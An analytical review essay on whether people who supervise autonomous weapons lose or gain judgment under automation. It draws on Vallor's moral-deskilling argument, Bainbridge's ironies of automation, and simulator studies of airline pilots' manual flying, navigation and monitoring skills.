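# Skill decay and new skills under automation: what aviation and medicine suggest about people who supervise weapons

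## What skill decay and reskilling mean, and why the question is asked of weapon supervisors

Some weapon systems can find, select and engage targets by themselves while a person, here called a *weapon supervisor*, watches over them. The supervisor may have to approve each engagement, or may only be able to stop one. Supervisors make fewer decisions than a soldier aiming by hand about whom to fire at, when, and with how much force, and sometimes they make hardly any. Do people in this job gradually lose their judgment about the use of force, or do they acquire a different kind that the job requires?

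Most scholarly writing on the question is argument. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature on how technology erodes moral skill. Pilots and clinicians, who have also handed part of their work to machines, are better documented. Researchers have tested them with and without the machines, and the results are the closest evidence there is, although landing an aircraft by hand and deciding to kill someone are not obviously the same sort of skill.

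### Vallor's argument from practice

In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) warned of *moral deskilling*, in which people lose the capacity for moral judgment because they no longer have occasions to exercise it. Her argument starts from Aristotle's account of virtue, in which people become honest by telling the truth repeatedly, at first with an honest person as a guide. In time they learn to see for themselves whom to tell the truth, when, and how much of it. On this view, restraint and courage in war develop in the same way. A person who knows what is right can still do wrong, but without skill in moral judgment even a well-meaning soldier will often fail.

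Automation then removes the practice. Vallor grants, for the sake of argument, the roboticist Ronald Arkin's hope that machines will one day apply force with fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers. Fewer civilians might die, and she accepts that any moral assessment has to count this. But soldiers would no longer make these decisions themselves, which is how they learn to make them well.

Vallor thinks the problem largely remains even if, as people are usually assured, a human stays "on the loop", meaning that the machine acts and a person can veto what it does. A supervisor with a fraction of a second to decide cannot investigate or reflect, and may have dozens or hundreds of machines to watch. Such a person might have less discretion than an air traffic controller. She also argues that to deserve the authority to overrule the machine, a supervisor must have made the same or similar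 decisions many times, gotten some of them wrong, and been corrected by people who already knew how to make them. Her example is a program that defends a computer network and asks a human for permission to counterattack. If programs have handled such decisions for years, the next supervisor has nowhere to learn how to make them. In a 2015 passage that Hovd (2023) quotes in *Tools of war and virtue*, she restated the point by asking what wisdom future humans on the loop will be able to offer the machines.

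Vallor argues that quick decisions depend on expertise too, in reply to the possible objection that soldiers have little reflective judgment to lose because they have always made snap decisions under terrible conditions. Without a good deal of moral knowledge somewhere in the chain of command, a military operation would descend into chaos, and rules of engagement do not help if nobody can apply them well.

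She does not claim that the loss is inevitable. Whether a technology deskills people is, in her words, "an empirical question that depends upon the particular context of use". Computers, for example, relieved many office workers of filing and copying and left them with more demanding work. Armed forces could automate only the tasks at which human judgment is gravely inadequate and leave other decisions to soldiers. They could also use software to point out morally important features of a battlefield, or to give soldiers feedback on how they tend to make decisions. Her 2015 restatement allows for moral reskilling as well as this kind of upskilling. She is doubtful about simulators because she suspects that a simulation lacks the moral weight of a real situation. She also notes that an army may cause the same loss without machines if it trains its officers to follow decision trees.

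The argument depends heavily on its first premise, that unused skills fade. This is familiar from languages and musical instruments, but moral judgment may behave differently, and critics such as Hovd doubt that soldiers learn it only in war. Even so, Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, argues that soldiers acquire military virtues through repetition on the job and will slacken once autonomous weapons do the job for them. The glossary of *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on teams of humans and robot swarms, gives as its example of moral deskilling a system with adjustable autonomy that routinely takes over when judgment matters most. Which decisions a person keeps may therefore matter more than how many they keep.

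### Bainbridge's ironies

Thirty years before Vallor, *Ironies of Automation* by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described a similar difficulty in automated industrial plants. In her account, a designer who considers the human operator unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that cannot be automated. These are an arbitrary collection, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

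Taking over from an automated system is hard. An experienced operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new level of output with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years only watching may perform like a beginner. The machine has also usually handed over control because something is wrong and the ordinary actions will not work, which makes the task even harder for a beginner.

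Knowledge fades as well. People recall most easily what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching does not replace. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to respond to a sudden alarm has no time to do this. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills that later operators would not have.

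If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person supervising it cannot check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, even though the plant may have installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough. Bainbridge called this monitoring an impossible task. She also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

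The same problem could arise with weapons. The machine would handle the plain cases, leaving the supervisor to decide about the aircraft whose transponder has failed or the truck that might be full of refugees. The supervisor would have to make these hard decisions quickly, after years without making easy ones. Bainbridge's short paper relies more on reasoning than data, though, and it discusses running plants and flying aircraft, not moral judgment. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and use a simulator where that is impractical. Weapon crews cannot carry out real engagements for practice, so they depend almost entirely on simulation and exercises. They would therefore be especially affected if Vallor is right to doubt simulators.

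### Skill decay, deskilling and the other terms

Writers on automation use several overlapping terms for these changes. *Skill decay* is the loss of an ability a person once had through lack of practice. Someone who spoke good Spanish at twenty and has not used it since may struggle to order dinner in it at fifty. *Deskilling* is the wider loss of skill in a worker or a profession when a machine takes over the task. Taxi drivers once had to know their city's streets by heart, but satellite navigation lets a newcomer do much of the same work, so the trade has lost skill even if no individual driver has forgotten any streets.

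*Reskilling* means replacing old skills with different ones that the automated job requires, as when a bookkeeper stops adding up columns by hand and learns to build spreadsheets and find the errors in them. *Upskilling* means improving one's own ability by working or training with the machine, as when a chess player goes over lost games with a chess program and afterwards plays better without it. *Never-skilling* happens when a trainee fails to acquire a skill because the machine did that part of the work from the start. For example, a driver who learned in an automatic car usually cannot drive a manual one because they never learned how, rather than because they forgot.

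Terms vary between fields. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" for the decline of a skill through disuse, which is skill decay as defined above. It adds a further failure, "mis-skilling", in which a trainee acquires a faulty ability that passes for real learning.

Vallor's argument contains two predictions. Officers who used to decide on the use of force and now supervise machines would suffer skill decay. Officers who join later and have only ever supervised would suffer never-skilling, and Vallor's question about where future supervisors will get their practice is about this second group. An army could avoid skill decay for a whole generation, while its supervisors still had their old experience, and then face never-skilling.

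Reskilling is also possible. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) proposes that people in the military exercise judgment over whether to deploy an AI system at all, so that its use does not become routine. This would be real judgment, but it comes earlier than the decision to stop a particular attack, and practice at one may not maintain skill at the other.

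### How to test for skill decay

A test for skill decay compares the same people's unassisted performance before and after a period of working with the automation. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) defines the change in skill as ΔK = K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is a person's unassisted ability at the start and K₁ is the same ability after a period of use. Fan distinguishes ΔK from Y, the immediate output of the person and the tool together.

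Suppose a group of operators takes a test in which they identify aircraft from 100 recorded radar tracks. A machine gets 90 right by itself. The operators take the test with and without the machine before it enters service, and again after a year of working with it. A comparison group works without the machine all year. The numbers below are invented.

| Correct identifications out of 100 | Before | A year later |
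|---|---|---|
| Machine group, machine off | 80 | 70 |
| Machine group, machine on | 92 | 91 |
| Comparison group, no machine | 80 | 81 |

In daily work, the unit used to get 80 tracks right and now gets 91. A commander who looks only at these results sees a real gain of 11. But the same operators, working alone, have dropped from 80 to 70. The comparison group improved from 80 to 81 over the year, so the best estimate of the effect on skill is (70 − 80) − (81 − 80) = −11.

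The assisted score hides a loss of skill because most of the score comes from the machine. Operators who accepted every answer would score 90 even if they had forgotten everything they knew. A supervisor is needed for the other ten tracks, which the machine gets wrong, and an average over all hundred shows little about how well the supervisor handles them.

Never-skilling can occur even while the scores in such a table rise, so detecting it requires comparing trainees who use the machine with trainees who don't. Over a year, a trainee's unassisted score might rise from 20 to 40 with the machine, while trainees without it rise from 20 to 75. Testing with the machine off also fails to detect reskilling, because an operator who has become very good at recognizing the machine's typical mistakes can't use that ability in the test. To measure it, a tester has to leave the machine on and present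 cases that it gets wrong.

Real trials have found that assistance can improve people's performance while they have it and worsen their performance without it. Fan summarizes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to a tutor built on GPT-4, a language model, raised their scores on practice problems by 48%. When they later sat an exam without it, they scored 17% below students who had never had it. Another version of the tutor, which gave hints but withheld solutions, raised practice scores by 127%, and its users showed no detectable deficit in the exam. The students were learning new material, so the result bears more on never-skilling than on decay.

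Contractor and Reyes (2026), whom Fan also cites, found an effect in the opposite direction. Access to an AI assistant raised people's later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them did not keep their gains once they lost access to the assistant. Participants chose how to use it, so the difference may arise because more motivated people asked for explanations. Fan interprets such results to mean that people learn a task partly through the effort of recalling information and correcting mistakes. If a machine takes over that effort, they may learn less.

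### Lost ability or reduced effort

People who score lower with the machine off may have lost ability, or they may have grown used to help and not be trying as hard. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, designed their experiments to reveal some of this drop in effort. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that would give them the answer on request and the others alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone faced the same three problems unaided. There was no penalty for a wrong answer, so a participant who pressed "skip" was declining to try.

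The people who had lost the assistant solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for those who had never had it, and they skipped 20%, compared with 11%. Skipping accounts for roughly half of the gap. The rest is wrong answers, which could come from weaker ability, carelessness, or missing the practice that the others had just had. The way participants were excluded may also have left more weak ones in the AI group. Liu and colleagues corrected for this in a second, larger experiment, and the gap shrank to 71% compared with 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant overall, though it appeared among participants who said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers.

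Each session lasted about a quarter of an hour. Adults do not forget how to subtract fractions in that time, so the experiments can hardly have measured the kind of skill decay that matters for a pilot or an officer after five years. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of people solving logic puzzles, should be read with similar caution. Participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, and those who had not asked solved 3.86, but the two groups may have differed from the start. Field studies of experienced professionals cover longer periods but can also be ambiguous. Critics of one colonoscopy study dispute that the doctors lost any skill, according to Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*.

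Testers can partly separate low effort from lost skill by paying people for correct answers or telling them that the result counts toward their license. If the score recovers, much of the drop was due to low effort. Testers can also allow an hour of practice first, since a skill that returns within the hour was only rusty. A weapon crew that expects an attack will presumably try hard, so a test on a quiet afternoon could underestimate its members' skill. But quiet afternoons make up much of a supervisor's working life, and a mistaken engagement can begin on one of them. A supervisor who has ten seconds to respond also has no time to practice a rusty skill first.

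This kind of testing is much easier in aviation and medicine than in war. An instructor can turn off the autopilot in a simulator and score what the pilot does next. A biopsy or later examination can show whether a doctor's reading was right. Real engagements are rare, and armed forces keep much of the record secret and often never learn whether the supervisor identified the target correctly.

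## Airline pilots flying without the autopilot: what they kept and what they lost

An airliner has several automatic systems, and pilots can switch most of them off one at a time. The *autopilot* moves the control surfaces to hold a height or heading or to follow a route. The *autothrottle* adjusts engine power to hold a speed. The *flight director* calculates how far the aircraft should pitch and bank and displays this as a guide, so a pilot steering by hand only has to follow it.

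Before departure, the pilots enter the route into the *flight management computer* as a list of waypoints, with courses, altitudes and speeds. The computer works out distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position, and directs it to each waypoint in turn, while a map display shows its progress. Another system monitors the instruments, reports failures and recommends responses to many of them. A pilot flying without these systems uses "raw data", reading height, speed, heading and position from separate instruments and deciding how to respond.

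Pilots flying on raw data need hand-eye skill to scan the instruments and move the controls. They also need cognitive skill to know where the aircraft is, what should happen next and whether an instrument is wrong. A weapon supervisor doesn't steer the weapon, so what happened to pilots' cognitive skill is the better guide to what might happen to supervisors.

### Four months without flying

In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots in instrument flying until they were proficient, then tested them again after four months without any flying. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), the pilots forgot surprisingly little of the hand-eye skills they had learned well, but became significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps they had completed, picturing the aircraft's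 position, doing mental arithmetic and recognizing abnormal situations.

*The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention, gives more detail from the 1960 technical report by the same three researchers. One group practiced the flight five times and another ten times, and after 120 days the group with more practice still performed better. Both groups lost more of their procedural skill than of their steering skill, and emergency procedures declined more than routine ones. An emergency procedure is a *fallback skill*, one that people need only when the automation or other equipment fails, and that they rarely use.

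According to Casner and colleagues, US rules still reflect this early research. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly alone in good visibility, but loses permission to fly on instruments after six months.

Some researchers doubt that how well people retain a skill depends on its type. Gawron quotes a 1976 review by Prophet, who saw no fundamental difference between steering and procedures after allowing for how well organized the task is. In steering, each correction follows from the one before, while the steps of an emergency checklist may have no obvious connection. If Prophet was right, people could remember a well-structured procedure about as well as they remember how to steer.

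Mengelkoch and colleagues studied people who had stopped flying. But airline pilots fly every week, and their job includes checking the computer's output, for example by roughly calculating for themselves where to begin the descent. This might be enough to maintain their skills.

### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Casner and colleagues tested this with sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, seven captains and nine first officers, in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, almost three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. All sixteen said they had practiced raw-data flying a good deal in their early training. Eleven still turned off the autopilot at least sometimes to keep their skills sharp but left the flight director on, and only two of the sixteen ever turned off everything.

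Most of the pilots had never flown to Memphis, the airport the researchers chose. A copilot working with the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice. Each pilot flew the arrival with the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle on, then by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and then by hand on raw data. They flew the final approach and the missed approach, in which the aircraft climbs away instead of landing, only in the two hand-flown conditions. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or so far off course that the indicator reached the end of its scale.

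| On the arrival | Autopilot on | By hand, with flight director and autothrottle | By hand, raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course errors | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Speed errors | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Altitude errors | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |

The differences on the arrival were not statistically significant. On the final approach, pilots made no errors with the flight director and a few on raw data. Those who left the approach path noticed quickly and broke off the landing. Pilots who had practiced recently did no better than the others, but since only two of them ever practiced on raw data, the study could hardly have detected a benefit.

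Casner and colleagues contradict themselves about which condition produced more errors on the missed approach. Pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one condition and 2 of 32 in the other, a statistically significant difference. In the text, they attribute the 12 errors to partial automation, which would mean that sharing control with a machine was harder than flying with no help. The arrival figures had already led them to suspect that pilots have trouble with an autothrottle that runs without the autopilot. Their results table, however, lists the 12 errors under raw data and the 2 under partial automation. The columns are in the same order in the table that Werfelman (2015) reproduced in *Use It or Lose It* for the Flight Safety Foundation.

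The table fits better with Casner and colleagues' comment that this busy phase seemed to overwhelm pilots' scanning and control, because a pilot with a flight director has less to scan. If the table is correct, hand-eye skill held up less well under pressure than they suggest in calling it "largely intact" and somewhat rusty. The result is too uncertain to support a general claim that partial automation is worse than none.

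### Navigation and instrument failures

The same pilots had much more trouble when the researchers took away the flight management computer and had them navigate by radio beacons, which none of them still practiced. Fifteen of the sixteen could tune a beacon, and fifteen could fly to it, so they still knew how the equipment worked. Their mistakes came later in the procedure. Four pilots read a descent from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to begin it, and the altitude errors averaged 4,686 feet. Four did not set the final approach course printed on the chart. Seven misplaced the point where they should abandon the landing if they could not see the runway, three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

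Casner and colleagues attribute the pilots' problems to a failure to keep checking the chart, working out the aircraft's position and deciding what to do next. The computer normally does nearly all of this.

The researchers then secretly disabled the system that announces instrument failures and introduced three faults. In the first, the pilot's altimeter lagged, and in the second, the pilot's heading indicator gave a false reading. The other altimeters and heading indicators in the cockpit still worked. In the third, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong.

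| Share of the sixteen pilots who | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Left the assigned height or heading, or came close to a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the fault | 81% | 56% | 94% |

The pilots nearly always noticed a problem, but they often did not check it against another instrument or act in time. All five who did not look at another altimeter left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed reading was false, fifteen of the sixteen flew on until the control column shook to warn them of a stall. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots resolved the problem after at most two stall warnings, and the rest had between 4 and 13.

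These tasks resemble a weapon supervisor's work more closely than holding an altitude does. A supervisor who suspects that the machine has misidentified an aircraft has to check the identification against another source and intervene before the weapon fires.

The study has no baseline, though, because Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that had flown without automation. Given their training, the pilots had probably once navigated well by radio beacon. It is less clear that they had once handled instrument failures well, since three of the sixteen did not report much early training in puzzling indications. Pilots who said they sometimes practiced such problems in their airline's recurrent training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covers a few familiar failures and does not prepare pilots for others.

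The study was also small, with only sixteen pilots. John Hansman, an aviation researcher at MIT who was not involved, told Inside Science that this was a reasonable number for this kind of simulator study because the work is expensive (*How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance*, 2014).

### What the pilots were thinking about

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20.0% of the time with the autopilot on, 11.7% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 6.9% when they flew on raw data.

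Pilots whose minds wandered more did not make more errors in course, speed or altitude in any of these conditions, but they made more navigation errors once the flight management computer was off (a correlation of 0.56). They also had more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76), although the researchers asked no questions during the failures and had to use the pilots' answers from the rest of the session.

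Casner and colleagues infer that cognitive skill survives in pilots who follow along while the computer navigates and fades in pilots who let their minds drift. Their evidence is a correlation from one day in a simulator, which cannot show what pilots had been doing for years. A tired or easily distracted pilot might both daydream and navigate badly that day without having lost any skill. With so few pilots, the true correlation between daydreaming and navigation errors could also be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. If the inference is right, supervisors could keep their skills by paying attention, but Casner and colleagues themselves question whether people can learn to monitor a machine better when it seldom fails.

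### Recent practice and precise control

Other researchers have found a clearer loss of hand-eye skill. For the thesis *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline. They flew an approach and missed approach in a simulator with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. Examiners rated 78% of them at the desired standard and 22% as noticeably weaker but still tolerable. Most of the pilots (77%) thought that working with automation had made their own flying worse.

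Total flying hours did not predict how well a pilot did, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their airspeed more steadily (a correlation of −0.44 with variation in speed). Recent practice would account for about a fifth of the differences between pilots on this measure. Ebbatson also tested dozens of other measures, so some of the weaker correlations may be due to chance. Pilots who had spent more years on older aircraft with little automation used the controls more smoothly, but did not keep closer to the intended speed or path. Ebbatson's evidence suggests that the old manual skills Bainbridge worried about can weaken well before the people who have them retire.

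Long-haul pilots make a useful comparison because they seldom land. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 pilots fly a raw-data approach in a simulator. The airline selected the pilots at random, so confident hand-flyers could not skew the sample by volunteering. In the previous month, the short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings each and the long-haul pilots two or three. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or years since flight school did.

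Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, an earlier paper that appears to use part of the same data. The captains' average deviation from the path was more than twice as large, and seven captains went outside the limits a pilot must stay within to keep a license, compared with two first officers. But the captains were on average twenty years older, and they were flying an Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the first officers' A320.

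The larger study partly accounts for age, because it included short-haul captains who were older than the long-haul first officers. It does not account for aircraft type, since all the long-haul pilots flew the A340. Airbus designed the A340 and the short-haul aircraft to handle alike, but *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a further analysis of the 126 pilots, acknowledges that the difference in type could still confound the comparison.

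Their analysis also suggests that some of the gap may come from how pilots choose to fly. Some keep correcting small errors, which takes effort, while others accept a steady small offset. When following the vertical path, short-haul pilots kept correcting in 77.8% of cases and long-haul pilots in 56.7%. Since the researchers had asked everyone to be as accurate as possible, it seems more likely that pilots who rarely land by hand have become used to tolerating small errors, or no longer correct them easily, than that they could fly more precisely but chose not to.

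These findings conflict less with those of Casner and colleagues than they first seem to. That study counted only gross errors, such as a course indicator at the end of its scale, usually two or more marks from the center. The Airbus pilots broke the license limit of one mark, and the averages capture far smaller deviations. A pilot could pass the 747 test while flying much less precisely than before. Pilots who seldom fly by hand seem to keep the basic ability to control an aircraft but lose some precision, which may matter in gusty wind close to the ground.

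Recent practice explains part of this, but none of these studies assigned pilots to practice or not. Pilots who enjoy flying by hand, and are good at it, may do it more often. Volz and Dorneich (2020), in *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*, avoided this problem for preflight calculations by randomly assigning participants to plan by hand, use an automated aid, or alternate between the two. A comparable trial of hand-flying would have to control how airline pilots fly for months or years.

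### Forgetting how the automation works

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a report Honeywell prepared for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examined the skills pilots use to manage automated flight. It compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight away for 12 to 24 months. The pilots flew seven scenarios from Phoenix to Los Angeles in a simulator.

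Pilots appeared to forget more about what the flight management system, autopilot and autothrottle do, and how they interact, than about other subjects. Their skills in collecting information, combining it and making estimates seemed more vulnerable to decay than their skills in predicting, planning and communicating. The pilots who had been away longest also did these first three tasks slightly less often. Time away did not explain all the differences, and groups of eight are too small to support many firm conclusions.

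If the finding holds, retraining does not solve the problem of skill decay. A soldier who stops aiming a weapon and instead learns how an automated one chooses its targets may forget that too, for instance during a year in a different post.

### Whether practice restores the skill

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Wijlens (2019), in *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, trained 38 beginners to keep a simulated aircraft level and retested them over the next six months. Their skill fell quickly at first and then more slowly, and they regained it faster than they had acquired it. According to Gawron, a 1972 review of many experiments concluded that people typically relearned a skill in fewer than half the practice runs of their original training. In a 1971 study, 25 minutes of teaching on the ground and an hour and a half in the air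 were enough to restore commercial pilots' lapsed skills.

Practicing procedures may not even require a simulator. Gawron describes a 1974 experiment in which people learned to land a simulated spacecraft and then spent four months without flying it. Those who had reviewed the task with checklists, briefings or similar methods showed no significant loss of skill, and none of them crashed. This is encouraging for weapon crews, who could rehearse the steps of checking and stopping an engagement cheaply and often.

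Occasional practice may be a poor substitute for doing the job. In the 1960s some US military pilots had no flying duties and flew only to stay proficient. In a 1967 study that Gawron summarizes, these pilots showed more deficiencies than pilots who flew as part of their work, from takeoff and navigation to bombing and landing. They had the most trouble with tasks that required taking in a lot of information while steering. Those who had gone two years or more without flying duties did worse than those who had gone less time.

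### Rules and advice on hand-flying

Regulators have encouraged hand-flying for more than a decade. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, traces the advice to 2013, when the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended hand-flying exercises in every pilot's recurrent training and more hand-flying on ordinary flights where conditions allow. The FAA issued similar advice that year, and in 2017 it recommended that airlines allow and even encourage pilots to disconnect the autopilot as often as is safe. EASA updated its advice in June 2025 and now recommends that pilots assess the risk before they fly by hand, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025).

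Binding rules require less. Since 2019 pilots have had to train in recovering from a loss of control. But Leonidov writes that, as of December 2025, neither American nor European rules specifically required pilots to practice hand-flying more often than at the yearly proficiency check, which includes only brief stretches of it.

It is hard to say from the research how often pilots should practice. Leonidov, who works for VietJet Air, proposes a schedule based on the formula R(t) = R(0)e^(−λt), where R is skill, t is time without practice and λ is the rate of forgetting. He assumes that pilots lose 30% of their cognitive skill over four months, which makes λ about 0.09 a month. At that rate, a pilot would fall to 80% of the original level, the lowest Leonidov considers acceptable, after about two and a half months. He attributes the 30% figure to Casner and colleagues, but they tested each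 pilot only once and did not measure any such decline, so a practice interval calculated from it has little support.

Airlines can also discourage the hand-flying that regulators recommend. Sunjoo Advani, head of International Development of Technology, surveyed training managers and chief pilots at just over twenty airlines. About 30% said they knew little about how well their pilots fly by hand, Halldale reports. All the European airlines in the survey trained hand-flying in simulators and on ordinary flights, but respondents said that many airlines discourage or forbid it with passengers aboard. Airlines also analyze recorded flight data automatically, and some pilots keep the autopilot on because they fear that an imprecise approach flown by hand will show up in the analysis. A military unit that reviewed every intervention by a weapon supervisor could similarly discourage supervisors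 from intervening.

Respondents to Advani's survey also said that less experienced pilots practice hand-flying less than senior pilots do. This could lead to never-skilling, where pilots never acquire the skill in the first place. Casner and colleagues tested only pilots who had learned to fly on raw data before relying on automation, and they warn that their findings may not hold if airlines reduce this early training.

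## Watching a reliable autopilot: experiments on monitoring

Monitoring an autopilot, ready to step in if it goes wrong, takes its own skills, even though it looks easier than flying by hand. If a pilot sets the altimeter to an air pressure of 30.22 inches of mercury when the correct figure is 29.22, the aircraft will be 1,000 feet lower than the altimeter shows, but the display will look normal. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) explain in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* that pilots catch this kind of mistake by following the weather reports during the flight, so they already know roughly what the figure should be.

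Mumaw and colleagues therefore describe monitoring as making sense of a situation. Pilots work out what the aircraft should be doing, look for the reading that would confirm it, and decide whether a difference needs action. The 747 pilots in Casner's study had trouble with this kind of thinking once the computer stopped doing it for them. If lack of practice caused the trouble, skill decay would make people worse at supervising the machine as well as at taking over from it.

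In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) studied 37 major accidents and found inadequate monitoring or cross-checking in 31 of them, according to Plane & Pilot's *Monitoring What's Going On*. But the board had chosen accidents in which the crew played a part, so the figure does not show how often monitoring fails on ordinary flights.

### The 1993 complacency experiment

By the early 1980s, aviation researchers were warning that reliable automation could make pilots complacent. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how this complacency affects performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's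 systems. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing malfunctions it missed than participants with the changeable one.

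When participants only had to watch the systems, with no tracking or fuel tasks, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability changed, so the failures were easy enough to see. People with several tasks probably learned how the constant routine behaved and gave their attention to the tasks that needed constant effort. If the routine had just gone from good to bad, they had a reason to keep checking it. The constant condition also included a steadily poor routine, which suggests that consistency matters as well as quality.

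Twenty minutes is far too short for skill decay. The participants could still detect failures but had stopped looking for them often enough. This is partly reassuring, since people can go back to checking more often. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of later research, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. According to *Humans and Automation*, another review, monitoring also depends on how busy people are and how noticeable the machine's status indicators are.

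### Professional pilots as monitors

In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet became absorbed in a landing-gear light that had failed to come on because its bulb had burned out. While they worked on it, they didn't notice that the aircraft was slowly descending, and it crashed in the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by dividing the work between a *pilot flying* and a *pilot monitoring*, who has to announce certain altitudes as the aircraft climbs or descends.

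In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) put the same sixteen 747 pilots in the monitoring role during the simulator session that also tested their manual flying. The pilots missed 35 of 142 altitude callouts (25%), and only one pilot made every callout. The pilots were experienced and knew that researchers were watching them.

Distraction accounted for many of the missed callouts. Pilots who were only monitoring when a callout was due made it 82% of the time, compared with 42% for those who were talking or operating equipment. Most of these interruptions were part of the job, such as answering air traffic control. The pilots did not get worse over the course of each flight segment, although people usually do in laboratory tests of sustained attention. However, the segments averaged only 16.5 minutes and the interruptions broke up the monitoring, so a weapon crew may still get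 worse over a long, uneventful shift.

Pilots also reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 36% of the times an experimenter asked. They had some control over when they daydreamed. During the approach, controllers left gaps between assigned altitudes, and pilots did most of their daydreaming in those gaps. They did not seem to miss callouts because of it. During the arrival, one assigned altitude followed another without a break. Pilots who reported unrelated thoughts soon after a callout was due had made 68% of those callouts, compared with 91% for pilots who reported thinking about the flight. Pilots began daydreaming at the start of each segment, probably because they knew from experience how rarely anything needs their attention.

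A missed callout is a fairly mild failure. Some pilots may have noticed the altitude and not announced it, and none of the callouts concerned a fault in the automation. But callouts are routine and pilots expect them, so they ought to be easier to catch than a rare fault.

*The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (Billman, Mumaw and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing real failures. Nineteen first officers monitored flights in a Boeing 737 simulator with a captain who was secretly working for the researchers. The captain chose unsuitable autopilot modes and asked for wing flaps at too high a speed. Other problems came from the instruments or from air traffic control. The first officers handled 68% of the problems satisfactorily, but individual scores ranged from 29% to 93%. Only 9 of the 19 handled a wrong altimeter setting well.

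Pilots with more flying hours tended to do slightly worse before training. With 19 pilots, this could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that pilots get better at monitoring simply by flying more.

### Where pilots look

In an eye-tracking experiment described by Mumaw and colleagues, Dehais and colleagues (2017) had twelve crews break off a landing unexpectedly. In the six crews that managed this best, the monitoring pilot spent 19% of the time looking at airspeed, compared with less than 12% in the other six. Some pilots evidently were not checking airspeed often enough, although pilots struggling for other reasons may also have had less time to check it.

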